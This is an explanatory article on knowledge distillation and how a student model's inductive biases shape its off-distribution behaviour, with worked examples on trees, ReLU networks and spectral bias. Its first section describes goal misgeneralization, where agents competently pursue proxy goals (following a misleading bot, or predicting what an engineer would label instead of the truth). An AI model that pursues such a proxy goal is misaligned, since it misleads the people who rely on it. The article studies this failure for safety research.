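# How a student model's inductive biases reshape what it learns from an aligned teacher off distribution

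## Distillation, inductive bias and goal misgeneralization: the background

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers run the teacher on a collection of inputs, record its outputs, and adjust the student until its own outputs on those inputs come close. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. It may also differ from the teacher in architecture, starting weights or input format, and these differences affect what it does off distribution, that is, on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the distillation data. This matters for AI safety when the teacher is aligned, meaning that its behaviour follows the intended goal on the inputs of interest, including ones absent from the distillation data. A student that closely imitates an aligned teacher on the distillation data may not be aligned itself.

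*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form. It built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had compressed an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) into a single model. The motive was that ensembles are accurate but too slow to serve many users. In a speech recognition experiment, a single distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models.

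Developers still commonly use distillation to reduce costs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer use, in which developers train separate experts in mathematics, coding and other domains by reinforcement learning (training by reward), then distill them all into one student. DeepSeek-V4 was made this way. These teachers are usually more specialized than the student but no larger.

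### Soft labels, hard labels and the loss

A teacher can give a student either a hard label, which is its single chosen answer, or a soft label, which is its full probability distribution over answers. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers hold much of the useful information. For example, a good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. A student that learns these ratios learns something about how the teacher generalizes.

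A confident teacher, however, expresses the ratios in numbers so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore introduced a temperature, T. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At temperature T = 1 the softmax gives the teacher's ordinary output, and a higher T flattens it. Suppose the teacher's logits are 6 for car, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they are 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, so the probabilities of the wrong classes are large enough for the student to learn from.

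The standard loss, the quantity that training reduces, combines the teacher's soft labels with the true labels. In the notation of Xie, Xu and Sanguinetti (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning*, slightly simplified, it is

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, s(1)) + λ · T² · KL(t(T) ‖ s(T))

Here y is the true label, and t(T) and s(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the true label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(t ‖ s) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ/sᵢ), is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the student assigns too little probability to answers that are likely under the teacher's distribution. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and at λ = 1 the student learns from the teacher alone.

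The factor T² keeps the two halves of the loss in balance when a developer changes the temperature. Without it, the gradient of the KL term would fall roughly as 1/T², because the gradient with respect to a student logit is (sᵢ − tᵢ)/T and the difference between the two flattened distributions itself shrinks roughly as 1/T. Many papers write the soft-label term as a cross-entropy instead of a KL divergence. As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which does not depend on the student.

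A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a soft label is the teacher's probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at one point in a text. Developers without access to those probabilities can train the student on text the teacher wrote, which amounts to using hard labels. The counterpart for agents is behaviour cloning. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a case of distillation in which the student has only a fixed record of situations and the teacher's actions in them.

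### Fidelity and accuracy

A student's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same top answer. Average predictive KL is the mean of KL(t ‖ s) over the inputs, and it also reflects how teacher and student differ on the less likely answers.

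Distillation often improves accuracy, which people mistake for proof that the student has copied its teacher. A student that scores higher than its teacher must differ from it on some inputs, and Stanton and colleagues found large mismatches even between networks of identical design. High agreement can also mislead, because accurate models often agree even when neither copied the other. If three models are trained independently and reach accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore recommend distilling a second student from an unrelated teacher, as a control, and checking whether it agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does.

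A student can also fail because its teacher is wrong. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a mathematical model in which the teacher lacks one hidden factor of the true task. They prove that as this factor gains weight, the student's error on the task rises while the error between teacher and student stays exactly the same. A low distillation loss is therefore no evidence that the teacher performs the task well. With an aligned teacher, the problem is that the student may behave differently on inputs where nobody compared the two models.

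### Why the labels do not determine the student

The distillation loss is an average over the distillation inputs, so it does not depend on the student's outputs on any other input. Two students that give the same outputs on every distillation input therefore have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs, and the loss does not favor either student.

Gordon and DesJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give a simple example in which a learner must work out which blocks are stable on a table. Its training examples are a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. In a distillation version of this example, a teacher labels the blocks by shape, and two possible students fit those labels perfectly.

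| Block | Teacher | Student that judges by colour | Student that judges by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue cube (training) | stable | stable | stable |
| Small red sphere (training) | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| Small blue sphere (new) | unstable | stable | unstable |

Neither repeating the two training blocks a million times nor using soft labels would distinguish the students. If the teacher gives the cube a 90% chance of being stable and the sphere 10%, a student that gives 90% to anything blue and 10% to anything red has a KL divergence of exactly zero on those blocks. Adding a single red cube to the training set would distinguish them.

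Real training procedures have the same gap. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, they varied choices as arbitrary as the random seed. The resulting models had matching scores on ordinary tests but different scores on tests built to probe particular behaviours. This variation matters because identically trained models should all have failed in the same way if the training data had simply pointed to a wrong rule.

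Soft labels can sometimes teach a student about kinds of input missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from a student's distillation data, and the student got 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set wrong. After they raised its bias term for the class "3", choosing the value that worked best on the test set, it classified 98.6% of them correctly. The small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits had evidently conveyed a good deal about what a 3 looks like. When the distillation data held only 7s and 8s, the student's error rate over all digits was 47.3%, or 13.2% after a similar adjustment. Rich labels on varied inputs therefore narrow the range of students that fit the data, but the result with 7s and 8s suggests that they narrow it less when the inputs are of only a few kinds.

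Developers can also add training inputs. This matters most for students that act or write step by step, since an early mistake takes them into situations that the teacher's examples never included. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a student with a small error rate ε in situations the teacher encounters can accumulate a total error that grows as εn² over n steps. In on-policy distillation, the student acts or writes first, and the teacher then labels or scores the resulting states and text. This covers the situations the student reaches during training, but not those it reaches only after release. A capable teacher can also give poor guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

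### Inductive bias

When several students fit the data equally well, inductive bias determines which one training produces. Inductive bias is whatever in a learning method, apart from the data, makes it favor one solution over the others. A learner needs such a bias, because without one it would have no basis for judging the blue sphere. Gordon and DesJardins mention the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learner beats another when performance is averaged over all possible problems, so a bias can only be good or bad for a given kind of task.

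Four sources of bias recur in distillation experiments. The first is the function class, the set of functions that the student can represent. For instance, a student restricted to straight lines is determined by any two points and extrapolates along that line, whatever curve the teacher follows. The second is the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the student's weights, which reaches some solutions sooner than others and may stop at the first that fits. The third is the initial weights, which may be random or come from pretraining on other data. A pretrained student starts with tendencies learned from that data. The fourth is the input representation. A student that receives colour and size but not shape cannot learn the right rule about blocks, however many labels it is given.

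Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) found in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation* that soft labels can pass on some of the effect of the teacher's inductive biases to a student with a different architecture, so the student's own biases are not always the only ones that shape what it learns. Researchers have to measure in each case how much of this effect transfers and whether it includes the part that matters off distribution.

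### Goal misgeneralization

Off distribution, a model can lose its competence, or keep it and pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed the bot, and it kept incurring penalties even though it could observe them.

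The episode with the misleading bot is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent off distribution but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally or desires it. They also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise the failure is one of ability.

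Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem from "goal misspecification", the term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses when the goal that developers or users give a model is a poor proxy for what they want. Goal misgeneralization can happen even with perfect feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that is always trained on correct labels and might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they behave differently on adversarial code outside training.

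The same argument applies to distillation from an aligned teacher. The teacher's labels are right on every distillation input, but they are also compatible with any other goal that recommends the same outputs there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) name two prerequisites: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. They argue that complex tasks nearly always meet both, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the learner's inductive biases favour the proxy. Their best-known agent ran to the end of a video game level instead of to the coin. In another experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, much like the student that judges blocks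 by colour. If a proxy is easier for a student to learn than it was for the teacher, the student could adopt it even from labels that contain no mistakes.

This shows that it can happen, but not how often. The closest thing to a systematic survey, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 off-distribution environments to try to predict an agent's behaviour from its training. However, it studies agents trained by reward, and a student learning from a teacher gets a different and often much richer signal.

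### What would count as evidence

An experiment that showed a student taking a wrong goal from a teacher with the right one would have to meet three conditions:

1. The teacher is aligned, including on the off-distribution inputs where the student goes wrong.
2. The student has high fidelity to the teacher on the distribution used for distillation.
3. Off distribution, the student competently pursues a goal other than the teacher's.

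If the teacher also fails on the new inputs, the student may have copied the teacher's flaw. If fidelity was already low in training, the student never learned the teacher's behaviour, perhaps because it was too small or because the optimizer did not find a good match. A student that merely breaks down has no meaningful goal.

Competent pursuit is the hardest of these to establish, because a low score off distribution could just as well mean that the agent's capabilities broke down. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this in game-playing agents by scoring each agent on the suspected proxy goal, which was never used in training, and on levels where the proxy and the true goal call for the same behaviour. An agent that does well on both but badly on the true goal where the two goals differ has kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal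 test, which compares how probable the agent's behaviour would be if it were optimizing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary fixed policy. They call the behaviour goal-directed when the first probability is higher.

These checks suit agents that act over many steps. Langosco and colleagues concede that in supervised learning, where a model only maps inputs to labels or numbers, failures of goal and failures of capability are hard to tell apart. A student that fits a curve can show clearly which bias acted and how far it drifted from its teacher, but it makes little sense to ask what goal it was pursuing. An image classifier that relies on the background of a photograph instead of the object in it is a less clear case. It can be described as doing a different task well, and whether that counts as having a goal is partly a matter of definition.

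## A regression tree and a ReLU network copying the same curve

Curve fitting is the simplest setting in which two students can match a teacher closely on the distillation data and then drift away from it in different directions. Suppose the teacher computes how far a car travels before it stops. If the brakes slow the car by 10 metres per second every second, then at a speed of x metres per second the braking distance in metres is

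g(x) = x²/20

The teacher is right at every speed, but the distillation data covers only speeds from 0 to 10. The output is a single number, so there is no difference between soft and hard labels, and each student minimizes the squared difference between its output and the teacher's.

The first student, a regression tree, sorts inputs by yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is above 7, and returns one fixed number for each final group, or leaf. Here the leaves are one unit wide, and each returns the teacher's average over that unit. The second student is a small neural network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The graph of such a network is a chain of straight segments, which here meet on the teacher's curve at the whole numbers.

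| Speed (m/s) | Teacher (m) | Tree (m) | ReLU network (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 (in range) | 4.51 | 4.52 | 4.53 |
| 10 (edge of range) | 5.00 | 4.52 | 5.00 |
| 11 | 6.05 | 4.52 | 5.95 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 4.52 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 4.52 | 14.50 |
| 40 | 80.00 | 4.52 | 33.50 |

At speeds between 0 and 10, the tree errs by at most 0.48 metres and the network by at most 0.0125. The network's figure comes from a standard formula, which says that a straight segment of width h joining two points of a curve misses it by at most h²/8 times the curve's second derivative, here 1/10. At a speed of 20, the tree's answer is 15.5 metres too short and the network's is 5.5.

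Finer pieces make both models more accurate in range but barely help outside it. With pieces a tenth of a unit wide, the tree's largest error in range falls to about 0.05 metres and the network's to 0.000125. At a speed of 20, the tree gives 4.95 metres and the network 14.95. As the pieces shrink further, these answers approach 5 and 15, while the curve's value is 20.

### Why a tree repeats its last value

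A tree learner chooses its thresholds from gaps between training inputs, so it has no threshold above 10, and the last one in the example is at 9. Every speed above 9, whether 9.5 or 9,500, lands in the same leaf and gets the same prediction, which is called piecewise-constant extrapolation. *Decision Trees*, a page in the documentation of the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, lists this among the method's disadvantages: tree predictions are piecewise constant, and "therefore, they are not good at extrapolation."

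In practice developers usually combine many trees, which improves accuracy in range but does not change what happens outside it. A random forest averages trees that it grows on random resamples of the data. Each tree is constant beyond its own last threshold, so the average is constant beyond the highest of those thresholds. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, and fits each new tree to the errors that the previous ones left. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026), which uses both methods to predict the properties of cement, writes the boosted prediction as

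ŷ(x) = ŷ₀ + Σₘ η · Tₘ(x)

where ŷ₀ is the average training label, Tₘ is the m-th tree and η is a number that scales each tree's contribution. Once x has passed every threshold, each term is a constant, and so is the sum. With several input features the same argument applies to each feature separately: if speed leaves its range while the slope of the road stays within its own, the prediction can still vary with the slope but no longer with the speed.

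*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) calls this the main weakness of tree ensembles in its field. It causes trouble when the operator extends a solar plant, when the panels degrade, or when the weather is unlike anything in the training data.

### Why the network continues in a straight line

The network in the example needs only ten units:

f(x) = 0.05 · max(0, x) + 0.1 · [max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) + … + max(0, x − 9)]

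The slope starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.1 at each whole number, reaching 0.95 at 9. Above 9 all ten units are active and stay active, so the slope remains 0.95. The prediction at 20 is therefore 5 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5.

Any finite ReLU network must eventually become straight in this way, but the architecture doesn't require a final slope of 0.95. An eleventh unit, −0.95 · max(0, x − 10), would leave every output between 0 and 10 unchanged and hold the prediction at 5 beyond that, much like the tree. More generally, *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) proves that for any finite set of points with a single input, some ReLU network passes through all of them and stays constant beyond the outermost two. Both versions of the braking network have the same distillation loss, so which one a developer gets depends on the training process.

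Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what gradient descent chooses. Their Theorem 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network (one hidden layer and one output layer) that learns by squared loss in what theorists call the neural-tangent-kernel regime. Take any direction v from the origin and move out along it to the point tv. As t grows, the change in the network's output over a further step h approaches a fixed multiple of h:

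f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βᵥ · h

The slope βᵥ depends on the direction and the training data. The convergence rate is O(1/t), so at ten times the distance the deviation from the final slope is roughly ten times smaller.

The regime is an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns in infinitely small steps. Under these conditions training has an exact solution. Define the kernel K(x, x′) as the inner product of two gradients, those of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to its weights. It measures how much a correction to the output at x′ also moves the output at x. In an infinitely wide network K stays fixed throughout training, and if one leaves aside the network's random output before training, its final prediction is

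f(x) = [K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ)] · K_train⁻¹ · y

where K_train holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and y holds their labels. Of all the functions that the kernel allows and that fit the labels, this is the one with the smallest norm, a measure of size that plays the role of an inductive bias here. The straight lines come from the hidden units. Along a ray from the origin each unit switches on or off at most once, and the share of units that have yet to switch shrinks roughly as 1/t. When almost none are left, the output is almost linear.

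Real networks are finite, and some have more than two layers, so Xu and colleagues also tested the prediction directly. They trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each one, starting at the edge of the training region, and fitted a straight line to them. The main text reports that R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99, but the more careful figure in the appendix is that more than 96% of the results were above 0.99. The networks' predictions usually became linear almost immediately outside the training data, much sooner than a theorem about large t would require.

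A formula supplied every label in these experiments, so it acts as a teacher that is right everywhere. The students still failed off distribution on the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

### When the straight line is right

If the teacher is linear, a student that extrapolates in straight lines can match it at any distance from the training data. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues shows that a two-layer ReLU network trained in the same idealized regime converges everywhere to a linear target g(x) = β · x as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every direction from the origin. A companion lemma shows that 2d examples are enough in d dimensions if they consist of one point along each axis of an orthogonal basis and the opposite of each point.

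A linear model needs only enough examples to determine its coefficients, but a ReLU network also needs examples in every direction, because it can have a different slope on each side of the origin. Speeds from 0 to 10 would fail this condition even with a linear teacher, because they cover only one of the two directions on a line. When Xu and colleagues fixed one input at a constant value or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, the error outside the training region became much larger.

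They connect this to spurious correlation. If camels appear only in deserts in a collection of photographs, some combinations of features, such as a camel on grass, are missing. The theorem no longer guarantees anything about these missing directions. The earlier blocks example had the same gap. Its training data contained no red cube or blue sphere, so judging by colour fitted the labels as well as judging by shape. The later experiments on shortcuts test what image classifiers do when such combinations are missing from the training data.

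The theorem also suggests a remedy for the braking student. If a developer supplies x² as the input instead of x, the teacher becomes a linear function of that input, so continuing in a straight line is correct. When Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, the networks extrapolated better to new masses and distances once their inputs included the nonlinear part of the force law, although this added no new information. The tree would gain nothing from the change, because cutting x² at 81 separates the same speeds as cutting x at 9.

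### Smooth units and other exceptions

Many modern networks use smoother units than ReLUs. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, often use the GELU, which outputs x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The output is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, so one might expect a GELU network to grow without limit on one side of the data and flatten on the other.

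In September 2026, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues published measurements in *Exactness at Inference* that contradict this expectation. They trained networks with 64 hidden units on f(x) = x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond both ends of that range, the ReLU network continued at its last slope. A network of sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network's output grew on both sides, with final slopes of +5.50 and −5.93. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, but the correct value for both is 40,000.

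The explanation is that 34 of the GELU units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so each group took over on one side. The simplest case is a pair of mirrored units:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x · (2Φ(x) − 1)

This approaches |x| in both directions, although each unit alone flattens on one side. The pattern held in 14 of 15 networks of various widths. In the other network, every input weight was positive and the left side flattened. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two, so how well a student seems to extrapolate depends on how far out it is tested.

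The same experiments show that the braking network is an idealized student. It was built as a chain of straight segments through points on the curve, and in 23 of 24 training runs, the trained network's largest error in range was greater than that of such a chain. With the width fixed at 12 units, increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error in range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by moving the breakpoints to better places. Even with more data, the network can't curve beyond its last breakpoint.

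Networks do not always extrapolate in a straight line either. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. Across eight datasets, they found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. There were exceptions, such as adversarial inputs. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determined the output. Under squared loss, the best such guess is the average label, which is 1.67 metres for the braking data. The tree predicts 4.52 metres, so a student that behaved this way would underestimate the distance even more than the tree does.

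A small change in architecture can also stop the growth. Layer normalization rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network bounded at any distance from the data. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In the paper's small experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with one normalization step soon levelled off. Results about plain ReLU networks therefore do not carry over directly to language models, which nearly always contain normalization.

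### Does a student need the teacher's exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from results like these. They argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that the computation's parts and operations map onto those of the process in a way that preserves the relations between them for every admissible input. For a parabola, a formula that squares its input meets this condition, but a chain of line segments fitted to the curve does not, however small its error on the data.

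Their best evidence is a case where ReLU networks succeed. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly. A network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates it with almost no error. They argue that if too little data or poor optimization caused the trouble with x², it should not disappear when the target is made of straight pieces. They add that the training data must also identify the right function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three teeth will not continue the pattern.

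The position is contested, and Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem. The best objection is that safe behaviour off distribution rarely requires exactness. At a speed of 11, a tenth beyond the range, the braking network underestimates a distance of 6.05 metres by 0.10 metres, or less than 2%. Hong and Kratsios prove that for any function whose slope never exceeds L, there is a ReLU network whose error outside the training region is at most a small constant plus L times the distance from that region. Gradient descent may not find the network they construct, but its existence shows that an approximation can degrade slowly. The criterion is close to true by definition if "generalizes" means exact agreement at any distance, but it has counterexamples if the word means an error small enough for the purpose.

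Rocha and colleagues anticipate part of this, replying that the criterion is about what a model computes, not how it scores, and that only exact agreement that does not decay under adversarially chosen shifts would refute it. That protects the criterion but makes it less relevant to most decisions about a student. A developer who knows that speeds will never exceed 11 can accept the braking network. Without such a limit, the criterion is a fair warning, because the network's error grows with the square of the distance from the data.

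### Which error is more dangerous

In the braking example, the tree is the more dangerous student. A car relying on it at 20 metres per second would start braking 15.5 metres too late, compared with 5.5 metres for the network. Both are failures of ability, since neither student is competently pursuing another goal. Neither student's output shows the failure, because each produces a number at 20 metres per second in the same way as at 5.

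A different teacher reverses the ranking. Suppose the teacher sets a drug dose from a patient's reading x. The dose is x²/20 units up to a reading of 10, then stays at 5 units, the highest safe amount. On readings from 0 to 10, its labels are identical to those of the braking teacher, so distillation yields the same two students. At a reading of 20, the tree gives 4.5 units, slightly too little, while the network gives 14.5, nearly three times the safe maximum. Olivier (2018) makes the same point in favour of trees in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a message on the scikit-learn mailing list, arguing that their failure to extrapolate can be a benefit when it prevents impossible predictions, such as a negative age.

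A held-out test from the same range cannot reveal either problem. On fresh inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10, the tree scores an R² of 0.988 and the network 0.99996. These scores are the same whether the teacher computes braking distances or doses, so the network scores higher even for doses, where it would cause an overdose.

The same thing happens with real data. Ziomek and colleagues trained several models to predict a structural property on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. The models learned from measured values instead of a teacher, so their scores reflect accuracy rather than fidelity.

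| Model | R² on held-out proteins of familiar size | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Plain ReLU network | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| ReLU network with layer normalization throughout | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The boosted trees had the highest score on proteins of familiar size and the lowest on larger ones. Layer normalization reduced the network's errors by making its predictions for larger proteins less extreme. Ziomek and colleagues caution, however, that continuing a linear trend may be the right choice on other data.

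## Tabular models copied into tree ensembles and small neural networks

The tree and the network that copied the braking curve were toy students, but developers face the same choice with real tables, such as loan applications and patient records. The most accurate models for small and medium-sized tables are now tabular foundation models, which are large transformers pretrained on many tables, most of them synthetic. To predict the label of a new row, such a model takes the whole labelled training table as part of its input and computes an answer without changing its weights, a process called in-context learning.

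Tabular foundation models are also slow. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) timed four of them in *Pocket Foundation Models*, and the fastest, TabICLv2, took 151 milliseconds per batch on a GPU. A fraud check may have to finish in under two milliseconds. Developers therefore distill the large model into a small one that works for only one table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a commercial tool that turns the company's model into either a tree ensemble or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. On the company's own collection of datasets with up to 10,000 rows, both kinds of student still outperformed tree ensembles trained directly on the labels.

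One teacher can have two students with very different inductive biases. The most important difference here is how they handle irregular features, which are inputs whose effect on the target involves sharp jumps or narrow intervals, such as age in a lending rule with an age limit. Trees represent such jumps easily, while networks trained by gradient descent tend to smooth them out.

### Why a network learns slow changes first

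Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to learn slowly varying parts of a function first. The kernel regime, which explained the straight lines in curve fitting, also explains this. Let r(x) be the student's output at x minus the teacher's. Under squared loss with learning rate η, training changes this error by

dr(x)/dt = −η · (average over training inputs x′ of K(x, x′) · r(x′))

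An eigenfunction φₖ of the kernel is a pattern of errors that this averaging multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λₖ, and otherwise leaves alone. If one writes the error as a sum of such patterns, r = Σₖ cₖφₖ, the equation splits into a separate one for each pattern, dcₖ/dt = −ηλₖcₖ. Its solution is

cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) · exp(−η λₖ t)

Each part of the error therefore shrinks exponentially at its own rate. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are sine and cosine waves, and higher frequencies have smaller eigenvalues. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias as faster decay of the error at lower frequencies. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time a network needs to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², which corresponds to λₖ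 ∝ 1/k².

Suppose the teacher computes sin(x) + 0.2 · sin(30x), a slow wave with a small, fast ripple. The student starts at zero and trains until the exponent ηλₖt for the slow wave reaches 9. The exponent for the ripple is then 9/30², or 0.01.

| Part of the target | Share of the variance | Exponent | Share of this part still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 96.2% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 · sin(30x) | 3.8% | 0.01 | 99.0% |

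The student has learned almost nothing about the ripple, yet it explains about 96% of the variance in the teacher's outputs. It would have to train about 460 times as long to also learn 99% of the ripple. A network fits the ripple if it trains long enough, so spectral bias concerns the order in which it learns. The bias leaves a lasting difference between teacher and student because developers usually stop training once the score on held-out data stops improving noticeably.

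A tree doesn't have this limitation, because its thresholds can be anywhere and the jump at each one can be any size. With 300 equal leaves across one cycle of the slow wave, a tree has ten leaves for each cycle of the ripple, enough to capture about 97% of the ripple's variance. Boosting helps further, because once the first trees have fitted the slow wave, the remaining error is mostly the ripple, which the next trees fit. Trees still need enough leaves, and enough data in each one, to follow such a pattern.

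Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named the effect and demonstrated it in ordinary finite networks in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the fit to the high frequencies most, which suggests that this fit depends on a precise combination of weights.

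In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained the network to distinguish two handwritten digits after adding a wave-shaped error to the labels. When the wave was fast, the network first learned the correct labels, and its error on clean validation data fell. Later it began to fit the wave, and the validation error rose. When the wave was slow, the network learned it early and performed worse throughout. Spectral bias can therefore protect a student from fine-grained mistakes in its labels, but it also delays learning the fine-grained parts of the correct rule.

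In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) found the same bias in modern image classifiers trained on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples of each class, so good classifiers are not simply the smoothest ones.

### Irregular columns, useless columns and rotated tables

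In 2022, tree ensembles were still the standard choice for tabular data, and researchers disagreed about whether newer neural networks could match them. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three kinds of tree ensemble with four kinds of network on 45 datasets, mostly with training sets of up to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 hyperparameter settings per model on each dataset. The tree ensembles did better on average, however many settings they tried. They then altered the datasets to find out which inductive biases were responsible.

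Their first alteration was to smooth the training labels. They kept the five most important features of each dataset and replaced every label with a weighted average of the labels around it:

Ỹ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · Y(xⱼ) / Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here K is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby rows more weight, and a larger width means more smoothing. The test labels were unchanged. Slight smoothing clearly lowered the tree ensembles' accuracy but barely changed the networks' accuracy. This suggests that the trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks had never learned.

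Trained with default settings on only the two most important features of an electricity-price dataset, a random forest reached 85% test accuracy and an MLP reached 80%. The forest learned many narrow bands along the date feature, while the MLP learned a much smoother boundary. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that some settings let a network learn these bands, but that they are hard to find.

The second alteration changed the number of uninformative features, columns that help little or not at all in predicting the label. Boosted trees lost little accuracy without the least important half of the columns, which means that many columns in real tables contribute almost nothing. Removing these columns narrowed the gap between trees and MLP-like networks, and adding columns of random noise widened it.

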